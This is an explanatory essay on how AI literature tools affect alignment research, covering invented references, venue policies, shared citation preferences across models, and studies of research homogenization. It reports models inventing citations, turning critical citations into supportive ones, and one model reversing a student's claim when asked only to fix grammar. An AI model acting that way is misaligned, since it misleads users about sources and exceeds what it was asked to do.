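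Readers in the study judged abstracts without seeing the papers, so it did not test whether they notice errors. It does suggest that style is a poor warning sign of errors, and current models write much better than Llama 3.1 8B, which is small and old.

Peer review provides more direct evidence. In its statement on invented references, ACL reports that reviewers caught many of them in submissions to its 2026 conference, but a final check of the accepted papers found more than 100 that cited nonexistent works. The detection company GPTZero found invented references in 50 of 300 submissions to ICLR 2026, another large machine learning conference. Some of the 50 had an average rating of 8 out of 10.

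Checking an answer depends on habit as well as ability. Tay cites the GhostCite survey of 97 researchers, in which 41.5% said they copied BibTeX without checking it. This result concerns the details of references, so it doesn't show how often people open the sources behind a chatbot's claims.

### What the venues now require

Venues where alignment researchers publish increasingly penalise authors who skip these checks. On 14 May 2026 (TechSpot, 2026), Thomas Dietterich of arXiv announced a one-year ban for authors whose papers contain clear proof of unchecked model output, such as an invented reference or a leftover note from the model. arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, told CERN Courier (2026) that the ban enforces existing rules and that suspect papers were straining staff and volunteer moderators. After the ban, some authors will have to submit peer-reviewed work, typically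 three times, before arXiv lifts all restrictions.

arXiv uses detection software and readers' complaints to find such papers. In Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026), research integrity experts welcomed the ban but doubted that arXiv could enforce it at scale. Their doubt is reasonable, given how many invented references have passed its moderation.

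The conferences have similar rules:

- **ACL.** By mid-May 2026, ACL had rejected the accepted papers with invented references, after people confirmed what the software had flagged. It argued that such references contaminate the scientific record and spread to other work. The authors may resubmit through the normal process.
- **NeurIPS.** In its 2026 handbook, NeurIPS (2026) treats invented citations as a violation of its code of conduct, because authors are responsible for everything in a paper. This is firmer than its January statement.
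- **ICLR.** For its 2026 conference, ICLR rejected papers with invented references as ethics violations. It used AI detectors only to choose papers for closer inspection, since detectors make mistakes. ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for research and writing papers*, which covers the 2027 conference, requires a section on AI use. Authors must report using AI to interpret results, but ICLR only recommends that they report using it to find or summarize literature.

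Since March 2026, LessWrong has required authors to put text that a model wrote or heavily edited in labelled blocks. They don't need to label text if a model only helped with research or light editing. The site automatically rejects a post if the text outside these blocks scores too high on its AI detector. LessWrong requires the labels because it considers a post a kind of testimony. Readers want to know what a person believes, and an author may be unable to defend a sentence that a model wrote. New Alignment Forum posts also appear on LessWrong, so the rule presumably covers them too.

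One researcher objected in the comments that the labels lump careful work with careless work, and that readers would skip the blocks. A moderator replied that authors, including experienced ones, often misjudge whether they stand behind a model's wording. The EA Forum (2026) had a similar problem when it relied on authors to disclose their AI use. Some disclosed too much and others too little, so in July 2026 it decided to try automatic labels.

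A label helps a reader decide whose judgement to trust, but it doesn't show that anyone has checked the references. A person can write a post themselves and still copy an invented reference from a chatbot.

### Checking one answer

Suppose the philosophy student asks a tool whether AI systems can do alignment research, and it replies:

"AI agents are better than human researchers at correcting failings of language models (Chen and colleagues, 2026). Language models are useless for theoretical work (Demski, 2023). Most alignment researchers now delegate their experiments to AI agents (a 2025 survey)."

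The times below are rough guesses for a careful newcomer:

| Check | What she finds | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | The paper and the forum post exist. She can't find the survey in an index, on the forums or on the open web. | 8 |
| Details | Demski's post is from 2024. | 2 |
| Support | The best agent method did beat the best human idea on all seven failings compared. Demski did get poor results when discussing technical safety with models. | 8 |
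| Scope | The experiment used small models and fixed tests, and the humans could not revise their ideas. Demski described his own experience, mostly with models older than Claude 3. | 12 |
| Omissions | Bowkis and colleagues warn about research that people find hard to supervise. Some theorists have since had substantial help from AI. | 20 |

After 50 minutes, she can conclude that agents have done well on some failings that existing tests can measure, and that reports on theoretical work are mixed. She should drop the third claim unless she finds other evidence for it.

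In March 2025, LessWrong asked authors who used AI for writing to spend at least one minute per 50 words and to leave out anything they had not verified. The tool's answer has about 40 words, so the minimum would be less than a minute, which is enough time to fix the wording but not to open a source.

### When is it quicker to read the source?

The student spent 20 minutes checking the support and scope of two claims, or 10 minutes each. Reading the paper and the post in full might have taken an hour and a half, so checking was quicker. But the time grows with the number of claims. Checking takes longer than reading when

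claims about a source > time to read it / time to check one claim

If a paper takes 60 minutes to read and each claim about it takes 10 minutes to check, checking more than six claims takes longer than reading the paper. For a forum post that takes 12 minutes to read, with 6 minutes per claim, the limit is two claims. The real limits are somewhat higher, because later claims about the same source are quicker to check.

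Checking all 60 citations in a review would take 10 hours at 10 minutes each. Checking a random sample is quicker but can easily miss the faults. If six of the 60 citations are faulty, a sample of ten will miss all six about 32% of the time. Bringing that chance below 5% takes a sample of 23, or almost four hours. Even then, the reader may learn only that the review contains errors, without finding the ones that affect its conclusion. If the conclusion rests on three or four papers, reading them would be a better use of those hours.

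## Do different models favour the same papers and views?

A reader who doubts one tool's answer can ask another, but this helps only if the second tool tends to favour different papers and views. In recent experiments, models from competing companies preferred many of the same papers, toned down disagreement in similar ways and offered the same kinds of solution first. If enough researchers rely on such models, they could become more alike in what they read, how they frame problems or how they write, an effect called homogenization. The experiments mostly concern other subjects, such as machine learning and climate policy, so their implications for alignment research are inferences.

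### A preference for famous papers

When models suggest references from memory, the real works they name are mostly ones that are already highly cited. Algaba, Holst and colleagues (2025), in *How Deep Do Large Language Models Internalize Scientific Literature and Citation Practices?*, gave GPT-4o the titles and abstracts of 10,000 journal papers and asked for as many references as each paper had. Only about 43% of its suggestions matched a real work in their database. About 90% of these works were among the top 10% most cited in their field and year. More than 60% were in the top 1%, over twice the share in the papers' own reference lists.

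Famous works are easier to recall correctly, so the higher citation counts could partly reflect which suggestions turned out to be real. To allow for that, Algaba and colleagues compared the real suggestions with an equal number of each paper's most-cited references. The real suggestions still had more citations.

All ten models in Naser's audit favoured highly cited papers. The real works they named had a median of between 359 and 1,132 citations, depending on the model, compared with medians of between 50 and 100 for the four fields. This comparison overstates the bias, because human authors also cite well-known papers more often than typical ones. The preference was strongest in two GPT-5 models and weakest in the two models that invented the most references, so a model that makes fewer errors may also choose more conventionally.

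The papers researchers cite with a model's help can differ from those the model suggests on its own. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (2026) found that the citations of researchers who adopted language models shifted towards newer and less-cited works.

In alignment, this preference would probably favour machine learning papers that outsiders also cite over a LessWrong post that every specialist knows.

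These studies can't show whether models respond to fame itself. *Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation* (2026) points out that correlations do not separate a paper's standing from its content. The most-cited paper on a method may also explain it best.

### Eleven models choose from 120 papers

For their August 2026 study, *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?*, Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues collected 120 real papers on knowledge distillation (training one model on another's outputs), each with between 50 and 500 citations. They kept the titles and abstracts but removed signs of fame by inventing author names, assigning years at random, and hiding the citation counts and places of publication.

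They then showed a model 30 of the papers, drawn at random, and asked for a short review or position piece that cited at most ten. They did this 120 times with each of eleven models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. These are the results for seven of them:

| Model | Share of citations going to its 12 most-cited papers | Papers it never cited |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30.2% | 15 |
| GPT-5 mini | 28.5% | 15 |
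| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 28.3% | 20 |
| GPT-5 | 27.8% | 19 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 27.1% | 11 |
| GPT-4.1 | 25.2% | 4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 23.3% | 2 |
| Random choice | 15.6% | 0 |

For each of the eleven models, the most-cited tenth of papers received between 23.3% and 30.2% of the citations. Random choice would give 15.6% rather than 10%, because some papers get more citations than others by chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro cited its twelve most-cited papers about 30 times each on average. A typical paper appeared in only about 30 of the 120 panels, so the model must have cited these twelve in most of the panels that included them.

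Luck is an even worse explanation for the papers that models never cited. A model that picks ten papers out of 30 at random has a one in three chance of picking any given paper. If a paper appears 30 times, the chance that the model never picks it is

(2/3)^30 ≈ 0.000005

Some papers appeared fewer than 30 times, which raises the average chance of a paper going uncited to about 0.00003. Random choice would leave 120 × 0.00003 ≈ 0.004 papers uncited on average, so nearly every run would cite every paper. The models left between 2 and 20 papers uncited.

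The models also largely agreed on which papers to cite. Alemohammad and colleagues calculated how much more or less often than chance each model cited each paper. A single shared ranking explained 68% to 73% of the variation across the eleven models, depending on how the researchers corrected for noise. Citation preferences correlated on average at 0.77 to 0.83 between models from the same company and at 0.63 to 0.70 between models from different companies. The researchers use the term "citation monoculture" for different models choosing the same narrow subset of real papers.

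The papers the models favoured tended to be about core methods or theory, and the ones they neglected tended to be about applications. For example, they favoured "Distilling Knowledge by Mimicking Features" and neglected a paper on 3D object detection.

A model might still have recognised the abstracts and remembered which papers were famous. To test this, Alemohammad and colleagues had models reword every title and abstract, then ran GPT-5 mini on the new versions. For the four rewrites that best kept the meaning while changing the words, its preferences correlated with the original ones at 0.96 or higher. The model was therefore not relying on familiar wording, though it could have recognised papers by their ideas. It is unclear whether the models absorbed human citation habits or share a sense of what a citable paper is like.

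### Would experts choose the same papers?

The models' agreement would not be a concern if any competent reader would make the same choices, so eight experts chose papers from 53 of the same panels under the same rules. Their twelve most popular papers received 18.9% of the citations, almost exactly the 18.7% expected from random choice with this smaller number of panels. The models' figures on the same 53 panels ranged from 24.5% to 31.9%. The experts listed papers without writing an essay, but asking the models to do the same did not make their choices less concentrated overall.

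This comparison is the weakest part of the study. One expert handled 41 of the 53 panels, although the result was much the same without that person. The experts' choices were close to random, which may mean that their tastes vary, or only that a broad request for a review gave them little reason to prefer one paper to another. A researcher with a specific question would have such a reason. The experiment also covers a single topic and leaves out the search step, where tools may differ more.

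Real tools usually show the model the authors' names as well, which can add another bias. In *Who Gets Cited?*, Jiangen He (2026) gave four models lists of real references with invented authors, changing only whether the authors had men's or women's names. GPT-4o favoured men's names when the numbers of men and women were unequal. Three of the four models favoured men's names when men were the majority on lists of at least 30 papers. None showed a clear preference when the numbers were equal.

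Suppose a tool searches a small field and finds 30 good works on whether people can supervise very capable AI. Ten come from researchers who run experiments, ten from theorists who prove theorems and ten from philosophers who question both groups' assumptions. An even selection of ten would include three or four from each school. If models shared a strong preference for one kind of work, each might include seven from one school and none from another.

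This is an inference from a topic without such divisions, and it is hard to predict which school would be neglected. The models favour core methods, which might help the experimenters, but they also favour theory, which might help the theorists. Most tools might neglect the same school, and a reader who compared several of them would then not notice the gap.

### Why a second model helps less than expected

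Combining models cancels out only the preferences that they do not share. Here are three invented papers, with the share of appearances in which each of three models cites them:

| Paper | Model A | Model B | Model C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourite of all three | 70% | 60% | 65% | 65% |
| Favourite of A only | 60% | 20% | 20% | 33% |
| Neglected by all three | 3% | 0% | 6% | 3% |

Random choice would give each paper about 33%. Averaging brings the second paper to that level, but the first stays far above it and the third far below.

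In the experiment, the models shared most of their preferences. Alemohammad and colleagues measured how many more papers two reference lists had in common than random choice would produce. An equal mix of all eleven models left 72% of this excess. The best possible mix left about 55% and used only the three models with the weakest preferences. The best single model left 60%, so adding the other two removed only about five more percentage points.

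Shared preferences also distort the estimate of how many works two searches have both missed, as a shared index does. If two models each choose ten papers from the same 30, chance alone would give them about 3.3 in common. Leading models in the experiment had about twice as many in common as chance predicts. With 6.7 shared papers, the estimated total is

10 × 10 / 6.7 ≈ 15

which is half the true number. A reader would conclude that the two lists together had missed almost nothing.

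When several models name the same title, the work very probably exists, as Naser found. Their agreement is much weaker evidence that the work is among the most important on its subject.

A second model is more useful for checking facts, because when the two give different answers, the user at least knows that something needs checking. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) found that models with similar accuracy disagreed on 16% to 66% of the questions in MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning.

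In pilot runs without the limit of ten citations, the models cited 22 to 27 of the 30 papers and showed no detectable preference. If the philosophy student wants a reading list, she might therefore get a more balanced view by asking one tool for every relevant paper and choosing from them herself than by asking five tools for their top ten. The tool would still have to choose for her if she asked for a short review.

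Alemohammad and colleagues also examined what happens when models' own papers join the literature. Eight models wrote papers over 12 rounds, and each round's papers joined the collection for the next. By the last round, the 120 real papers were about 8% of the collection but received about 16% of the citations. The models cited a real paper 63% of the times they saw one, up from 33% at the start. They agreed much less about one another's papers than about real ones, with correlations between their preferences of 0.20 and 0.68 respectively.

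### Models cite less critically

Models also differ from human authors in what they write about the works they cite. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Citing Less Critically*, took 1,746 papers from the 2025 ACL, EMNLP and NAACL conferences and removed the sentences containing citations, almost 64,000 in all. Six models each had to replace every missing sentence with one that cited the same number of real works, using the surrounding sentences, the section heading and the paper's title. The models had no search tool and had finished training before the papers appeared.

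Another model then labelled every sentence, human-written or generated, as supporting the cited work, contrasting with it or only mentioning it. Contrasting sentences include those that criticise the cited work, report contrary findings or claim to improve on rival methods.

| Writer | Contrasting citations | Human contrasts that the model kept |
|---|---|---|
| Human authors | 19% | – |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 17% | 51% |
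| GPT-5.1 | 14% | 45% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 14% | 45% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 13% | 43% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 11% | 38% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 11% | 35% |

The unrounded range for the models is 10.7% to 17.2%. In one case, the human authors cited a study to argue that language models lack a functional theory of mind, the ability to reason about what others think and use that reasoning in decisions. GPT-5.1 filled the gap with a different paper and wrote that language models can show such abilities. A reader of GPT-5.1's version would not learn that researchers dispute the point.

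The models turned 12.5% to 31.1% of contrasting sentences into supporting ones, but only 3.6% to 7.6% of supporting sentences into contrasting ones. Some contrast will inevitably be lost, because the surrounding sentences don't always show that the author was about to object. But guesswork should produce errors in both directions at similar rates.

The percentages are rough because the labelling model agreed with the majority of three human annotators on only 73% of a sample. But the annotators saw the same shift in sentences that GPT-5.1 had replaced, labelling 26% of the originals as contrasting, compared with 18% of the replacements.

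Live web search did not make GPT-5.1 write more contrasting sentences. On a separate sample in which a third of the human sentences were contrasting, the model wrote contrasting sentences 10.9% of the time without search and 10.2% with it. Liu and colleagues tested search only with this model, which newer ones have since replaced.

The gap was especially clear in discussion sections. Human authors used contrasting citations there about 16% more often than their average across sections, while the models used them 11% to 51% less often than their own average. Liu and colleagues suggest that models draw contrasts better when they can base them on something concrete, such as an experimental result, than when they have to rely on argument. If so, the problem could be worse for conceptual alignment research, which consists mostly of argument. The study probably includes some alignment papers, since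 EMNLP 2025 had an area for the subject, but the results aren't broken down by subject.

Suppose a forum post on debate says that critics expect a dishonest debater to overwhelm the judge. A tool might summarize this as "researchers have studied how judges perform in debates." That is true, but a newcomer would mistake a dispute between two schools for a shared research programme.

Asking models to sort rival positions may avoid this. *Can LLMs extract scientific consensus?* (2026) used models to map the literature on high-temperature superconductivity, a field with several rival explanations. The models recovered links between the proposed mechanisms, the evidence and the types of material, and traced how an early dominant theory gave way to competing hypotheses. So models can keep rival positions apart when the task is to sort them. An alignment tool could record each work's position, and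 whom it opposes, before writing any summary.

### Older works, wider circles

In Liu and colleagues' study, models also chose better-known works, which in most cases had 1.3 to 4.5 times as many citations as the works human authors cited for the same purpose. The gap was smaller for works cited as a contrast, and two models chose somewhat less-cited works than people did. But the works that models cited as a contrast were 1.6 to 3.3 years older than the human choices. Human authors tend to disagree with recent, lesser-known papers. Alignment research moves fast, so a tool that favours older papers for contrast might describe an argument that both sides have since dropped.

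These figures cover only the references that matched a record of a real work. Depending on the model, 18% to 61% of references matched no record, and the model had invented or garbled many of those.

Models cite a paper's own authors and their collaborators less often than human authors do, which may be an advantage. Liu and colleagues built a network of 2.1 million researchers and counted the steps between the citing and cited authors, where one step links two people who have written a paper together. The average distance was 3.40 steps for human citations and 3.65 to 3.89 for the models'. Citations to the citing authors themselves or their direct co-authors made up 7% to 10% of human citations and no more than 1.6% of any model's.

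The models were not told who wrote each paper, so they could hardly have favoured the author's colleagues. The network could also place only about a quarter of the human citations. Still, a tool that has no information about a researcher's friends might be useful in a field with rival schools. In 2022, Kirchner and colleagues found few connections between work on the foundations of alignment and applied research. A model could point an applied researcher to theorists they have never met, although it would probably suggest the most famous ones.

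### Which solution comes first?

A model can explain several views when asked and still offer the same one first every time. In *Narrowing the Horizon*, Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026) asked 29 models for the best way to deal with climate change, using 64 wordings and collecting 50 answers to each. They compared base models, which have learned only to continue text, with post-trained versions, which were trained further on instructions and ratings to act as assistants.

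In eight model families, post-training made renewable energy far more prominent, while political change and alternative economic systems almost disappeared from the answers. The odds that a large post-trained model mentioned renewable energy were about 45 times those for a small base model. If the small base model mentioned it in 10% of its answers, for example, the large post-trained model would mention it in about 83%.

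Peter and colleagues found similar narrowing on poverty and homelessness. Post-training made models more likely to propose universal basic income and job retraining, and less likely to propose reforms to pensions or to how landlords operate.

A narrower range of answers is sometimes an improvement, since post-training also removes toxic and irrelevant text. A question that asks for the best solution in one sentence also forces a choice, as the limit of ten citations did. But a user who always sees the same choice may not realise there are others. Telling four commercial models to brainstorm before answering helped only a little. A model trained specifically on climate questions kept more of the original variety. None of the models had a search tool, which might have brought in other solutions.

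If the same thing happens with alignment, a newcomer who asks for the most promising approach will tend to hear about whichever one post-training has made prominent. Demski's complaint that Claude kept proposing constitutional AI fits this pattern, though it is one person's experience. Asking for the main approaches and the strongest critics of each would at least avoid making the model pick one.

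### From the model's views to the writer's

A model's habits can also affect what its users argue. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2025) describes a loop in which models favour common expressions and ideas, which people then absorb into their own writing and reasoning. Experiments support the part about writing.

Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, had 100 people write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and randomly chose which of them could use GPT-4o mini. The share of essays that took no side was 68.9% higher among people who had the model write much of their text than among people without access. These heavy users were about as satisfied with their essays as everyone else, but found them less creative and less in their own voice. People who used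 the model mainly for information or advice wrote essays much like those of people without access.

Participants decided how heavily to use the model. People with weak opinions may have been more willing to let it write, and they might have written neutral essays without it. The figure therefore doesn't measure how much of the neutrality came from the model.

A second experiment avoids this problem by starting from the same drafts. Abdulhai and colleagues took 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written in 2021, along with an expert's comments on each. They had GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku revise the drafts, then compared the results with the students' own revisions, using embeddings to measure changes in meaning. The students' changes were small and went in many directions, while all three models made larger changes in a common direction. The examples suggest that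 the models moved the essays towards support for self-driving cars.

Claude Haiku was asked only to correct the grammar in one student's text, but it changed the claim that the benefits did not outweigh the drawbacks to the claim that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits. A researcher who defends a minority view and has a model tidy the text would need to check that the model hasn't changed the argument.

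Models may also favour the same qualities in research. Abdulhai and colleagues compared reviews of about 9,000 papers submitted to the ICLR 2026 conference. Each paper had one review that detection software classified as human and one classified as model-written. The model-written reviews gave scores about a point higher on average. They focused less on clarity and significance, and more on whether a method was reproducible and would work at a larger scale.

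Those criteria suit experiments. A philosophical argument about what it means to supervise a more capable system has no results to reproduce and no method to scale up. A tool that used similar criteria to recommend alignment research to newcomers would probably rank such arguments low, and tools built on other models might well do the same.

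## Has research become more uniform since these tools spread?

Large studies of published papers have found that research using AI covers a narrower range of topics than other research, that few long-term trends have changed since ChatGPT's release, and that scientists are entering new fields more often than before. These findings are mostly compatible because the researchers compared different groups and measured different kinds of breadth. None of these studies shows what has happened in alignment research.

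### How a field can narrow while its researchers broaden

Suppose a small field has four researchers, each with one popular topic and one that nobody else studies. An AI tool then points them all towards the popular topics, and they drop the unusual ones. (Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a model.)

| Researcher | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | Debate, decision theory | Debate, interpretability, sycophancy |
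| Ben | Interpretability, logic | Interpretability, sycophancy, jailbreaks |
| Chloe | Sycophancy, moral philosophy | Sycophancy, jailbreaks, debate |
| Dev | Jailbreaks, game theory | Jailbreaks, debate, interpretability |

Each researcher now works on three topics instead of two, and two of the three are new to them. But the field as a whole has gone from eight topics to four.

Entropy, a common measure of spread, captures both changes. If each topic has a share p of the work,

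entropy = −Σ p log₂ p

Two equally common topics have an entropy of 1 bit, four have 2 bits and eight have 3. When everyone does the same amount of work,

field's entropy = average entropy of each researcher's work + differences between researchers

Before the tool arrived, the field's topic diversity was 3 bits, with 1 bit within each researcher's work and 2 bits from differences between researchers. Afterwards the total is 2 bits, with 1.58 within and 0.42 between. Someone who looked only at individuals would conclude that research had become more varied, although the field has lost half its topics.

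### Research that uses AI is narrower

In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus* (Nature, January 2026), Hao, Xu and colleagues compared papers that used AI with papers that did not, in a set of 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. Software classified 310,957 of them, or 0.75%, as using AI, based on their titles and abstracts.

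Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who did not, and received nearly five times as many citations. As a group, however, their papers covered less ground. To measure this, Hao and colleagues computed an embedding for each paper, drew 1,000 papers at random and averaged their embeddings to find the centre. Then

knowledge extent = distance from the centre to the farthest paper

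They repeated this 1,000 times for each kind of paper. The median extent was 4.63% smaller for papers that used AI.

The 4.63% figure is a difference in extent, not the share of topics that have disappeared. A single unusual paper sets the extent of a 1,000-paper sample, so the other 999 could bunch together without changing it much. Entropy, which accounts for every paper, was also lower for the AI papers, so the result doesn't depend on a few outliers.

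The figure also doesn't measure change over time. A field can gain a cluster of similar AI papers without losing any other work. It narrows only if the scientists who wrote those papers would otherwise have done more varied work, and comparing two kinds of paper can't establish that.

Hao and colleagues also report 22% less engagement between scientists, by which they mean citations between papers that build on the same earlier work. If n papers cite the same work, and k pairs of them are linked by a citation,

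engagement = 2k / (n(n − 1))

Ten papers form 45 pairs. If nine pairs are linked, engagement is 20%, and a 22% reduction would leave about seven linked pairs. Hao and colleagues describe the result as "lonely crowds", in which many people work on a popular topic but take little notice of one another. Yet the papers citing a given AI paper covered a range 3.46% wider, on average, than those citing a given non-AI paper. The narrowing appears only when many AI papers are taken together.

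Most of the AI in this study is much older than ChatGPT. The most common methods included support vector machines, which sort data into categories, and principal component analysis, which condenses many measurements into a few. Scientists mainly use such methods to process data and find patterns, not to choose what to read. Hao and colleagues think AI draws scientists towards subjects with plenty of data, which is a different process from a chatbot suggesting the same reading to all its users. They found similar patterns from 2023 onwards, but consider that analysis preliminary.

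Their method also misses AI use that a title or abstract doesn't mention. A biologist who found every reference with ChatGPT would normally count as not using AI. They also left out the fields closest to alignment, computer science and mathematics, where researchers develop AI methods.

### Few trends changed after 2022

*Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026) did include computer science and looked for changes over time in the full text of about 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025.

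They represented each paper by the share of its scientific terms that each term made up, then compared 100,000 random pairs of papers from each year. Their measure, the Jensen–Shannon distance, uses the same arithmetic as the example with four researchers:

distance² = entropy of the two papers combined − average entropy of each paper

The distance is 0 if two papers use the same terms in the same proportions and 1 if they have no terms in common. If "debate" made up half of each paper's terms and a term unique to that paper made up the rest, the distance would be √0.5, or about 0.71. A year's topic diversity is the average distance between its papers.

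To find out whether ChatGPT's release coincided with a change, Bekkerman and colleagues fitted a line to each discipline that could bend in 2022. The table gives the slopes in thousandths of a point per year:

| Discipline | 2015–2022 | After 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer science | −1.86 | −1.13 |
| Mathematics | −0.16 | +0.25 |
| Physics | −0.27 | −0.12 |
| Health sciences | −0.18 | −0.66 |
| Life sciences | −0.15 | −0.52 |

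Computer science papers were becoming more alike long before 2022, and the trend then slowed. Bekkerman and colleagues attribute the growing similarity to the field's increasing focus on deep learning and, later, generative AI. Language models may therefore have made computer science more uniform by becoming a popular research topic, whatever their effect as reading tools.

Bekkerman and colleagues excluded 105 stock phrases from the figures for health and life sciences. With the phrases included, variety seemed to fall sharply after 2022, but much of the similarity came from standard passages about licensing, data and each author's role. Without them, variety still fell more than three times as fast after 2022 as before. Neither change was statistically significant, and the researchers suspect that they missed some boilerplate. They may be right, but with only three years of data after 2022,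 the test could easily miss a modest effect.

*Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) gives more reason for caution about medicine. It analysed 38.9 million papers in medicine and social science and found that the range of medical topics expanded after language models arrived, then contracted. The data came from OpenAlex, which mainly holds abstracts and bibliographic records, so boilerplate in full texts is a less likely explanation for this result.

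### Writing has changed more than topics

Wording changes faster than a research programme does. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (Miletić and Falk, 2026) compared 37,760 language-processing papers from before and after ChatGPT's release. About 13% of the words used in both periods had become significantly more or less common. The topics were broadly comparable, though the researchers chose the periods and conferences partly for that reason.

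Writing can become more varied in some ways and more uniform in others. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) examined 44 years of papers from CHI, the main conference on how people use computers. Recent papers had a more varied vocabulary than earlier ones, and their sentence lengths varied as much as before. But papers from 2021 to 2025 shared about a tenth more four-word phrases than those of the previous decade.

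Embeddings and word counts pick up style as well as subject, which makes topics harder to measure. If two authors have the same model polish their abstracts, their papers may seem more similar even though the research hasn't changed.

### Individual scientists are ranging more widely

In *Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era*, Zheng, Hong and colleagues (2026) followed 775,323 scientists, mostly in biomedicine, and sorted their papers into 26 broad fields. In 2025, 35.5% of the scientists published in a field that was new to them, up from 30.4% in 2022. If the earlier trend had continued, the figure would have been about 29%.

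Zheng and colleagues then estimated how closely each scientist's recent writing resembled a model's. They compared 244,062 scientists whose papers showed strong signs of AI with 211,911 whose papers showed almost none, matching them on career stage, field, type of country and productivity. The first group was already entering more new fields than the second before 2023, when few people had such tools, and the gap widened afterward.

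The researchers call this "selection-plus-reinforcement", meaning that adventurous scientists are more likely to adopt AI, which may then help them explore further. Suppose that before ChatGPT, 35% of the scientists who later adopted AI and 30% of the others entered new fields, and that afterwards 42% and 34% did. The gap would have grown from 5 points to 8, so at most 3 points could be an effect of the tools. Even that increase might have happened without them if the gap was already growing.

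The sample also favours people who published often after 2022. Each scientist needed at least three papers in PubMed Central from 2023 to 2025, but only three from all the years before 2022. Someone who publishes more has more chances to enter a new field. Zheng and colleagues still found an increase after adjusting for the number of papers, so this probably doesn't explain the whole increase. Changes in funding and in habits of collaboration after the pandemic could also have contributed.

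As individual scientists broadened their research after 2022, papers in the major fields spread more evenly across more than 3,000 topics. Scientists who published outside their main field also spread more evenly across other fields. The convergence in the example with four researchers is therefore possible but not inevitable.

Zheng and colleagues also measured how much a paper's references differed from those in the author's recent work. The difference grew most among established scientists and hardly changed among junior ones. It also grew strongly in low- and middle-income countries where English is not the main language, especially China, which would make sense if the tools lower language barriers.

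### What users of language models cite

In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues examined whether researchers read differently once they start using these tools. Using 2.1 million preprints from January 2018 to June 2024, they dated each author's adoption from the first abstract that appeared to contain model-written text. They then compared the change in what adopters cited with the change among similar authors who had not adopted the tools.

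Adopters became 11.9% more likely to cite books. The works they cited were about four and a half months newer on average and had about 2% less citation impact. These shifts are small, but they go in the opposite direction from the models' bias toward famous papers. People usually choose from what a model suggests, which may partly explain this.

Adopters may differ from other authors in ways that also affect what they cite. To get around this, Kusumegi and colleagues used the release of Bing Chat in February 2023, which put a language model into Microsoft's search engine. From 246 million views and downloads on arXiv, they calculated

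effect = change among visitors from Bing − change among visitors from Google

Subtracting the Google figure removes anything that affected both groups, such as a new batch of popular papers. Visitors from Bing opened books 26.3% more often, and the documents they opened were less cited and about two months newer. This is stronger evidence because the date of the change did not depend on any researcher's decision. It isn't conclusive, since the chatbot may have attracted people to Bing who already read differently.

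Neither comparison shows whether the tools led users to the same papers. If a tool recommended the same ten obscure papers to everyone, each person would cite lesser-known papers, but their reference lists would become more alike. The data also end before deep research agents became common.

In *LLM assisted writing deserves empirical evaluation*, Feng, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied 69,209 papers in health informatics, which applies computing to medicine. Papers that showed signs of AI-assisted writing cited more works, on a wider range of topics, but their titles and abstracts were more typical of their topics. Researchers who used AI may have read widely and then chosen conventional subjects, or a model may simply have made their abstracts sound more typical.

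### Why the results differ

| Study | What the researchers compared | Main fields | Whose breadth | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hao and colleagues | Papers using any AI method with other papers | Natural sciences and medicine | Groups of papers | Narrower with AI |
| Bekkerman and colleagues | Trends before and after 2022 | Computer science, mathematics, physics, biomedicine | Whole disciplines | Few clear breaks |
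| Zheng and colleagues | Trends before and after 2022, and scientists with more or less AI-like writing | Mostly biomedicine | Individuals and whole fields | Wider |
| Kusumegi and colleagues | Authors before and after adopting language models, relative to non-users | Subjects on three preprint sites | Works cited | More books, newer and less-cited works |

The first two results can both be true because AI papers are a small share of the total. If 0.75% of papers use AI, only about one in 18,000 randomly chosen pairs will consist of two AI papers, so AI papers could be very similar to one another and still hardly affect a discipline's average.

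For literature tools, the comparisons over time are more relevant than the one between AI papers and others, since almost nobody used such tools before 2022. Those comparisons over time show little sign so far that language models have narrowed what scientists study, except perhaps in medicine. But what researchers read can take years to affect what they publish, and the current tools are much newer than most of these papers.

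### Has anyone measured this in AI safety?

*Paper Espresso* (2026) offers some evidence about AI research in general. It tracked the topics of 13,388 AI papers from May 2023 to March 2026 and found that their monthly entropy stayed around 7.9 bits, equivalent to about 240 equally common topics. New topics kept appearing. But the series begins six months after ChatGPT's release, so it can't show whether topics were more varied before.

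*Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) comes closest to measuring whether AI safety research has become more uniform. Silva and Oduro used language models to classify 69,290 papers accepted at ten conferences from 2020 to 2025, and counted 2,182 as safety research. Interpretability fell from 55.9% of safety papers in 2020 to 32.5% in 2025. Agent foundations, the mathematics of agents and goals, fell from 17.6% to 0.6%.

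The second fall is less dramatic in numbers of papers. In 2020, safety made up 0.5% of the 6,946 accepted papers, or about 35, and 17.6% of those, about six, were on agent foundations. In 2025, safety made up 6.4% of 20,160 papers, or about 1,290, and 0.6% of those, about eight, were on agent foundations. The conferences accepted roughly as many agent foundations papers as before, while the number of safety papers grew more than 35-fold.

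Whether this counts as narrowing depends on the measure. The largest topic has become less dominant, which suggests more variety, but conceptual work is now a tiny part of the total. Much of that work appears on forums, which Silva and Oduro did not count. Some subjects were almost absent throughout. Silva and Oduro, who were investigating whether safety research addresses harm to Black people, found that only eight of the 2,182 papers mentioned race.

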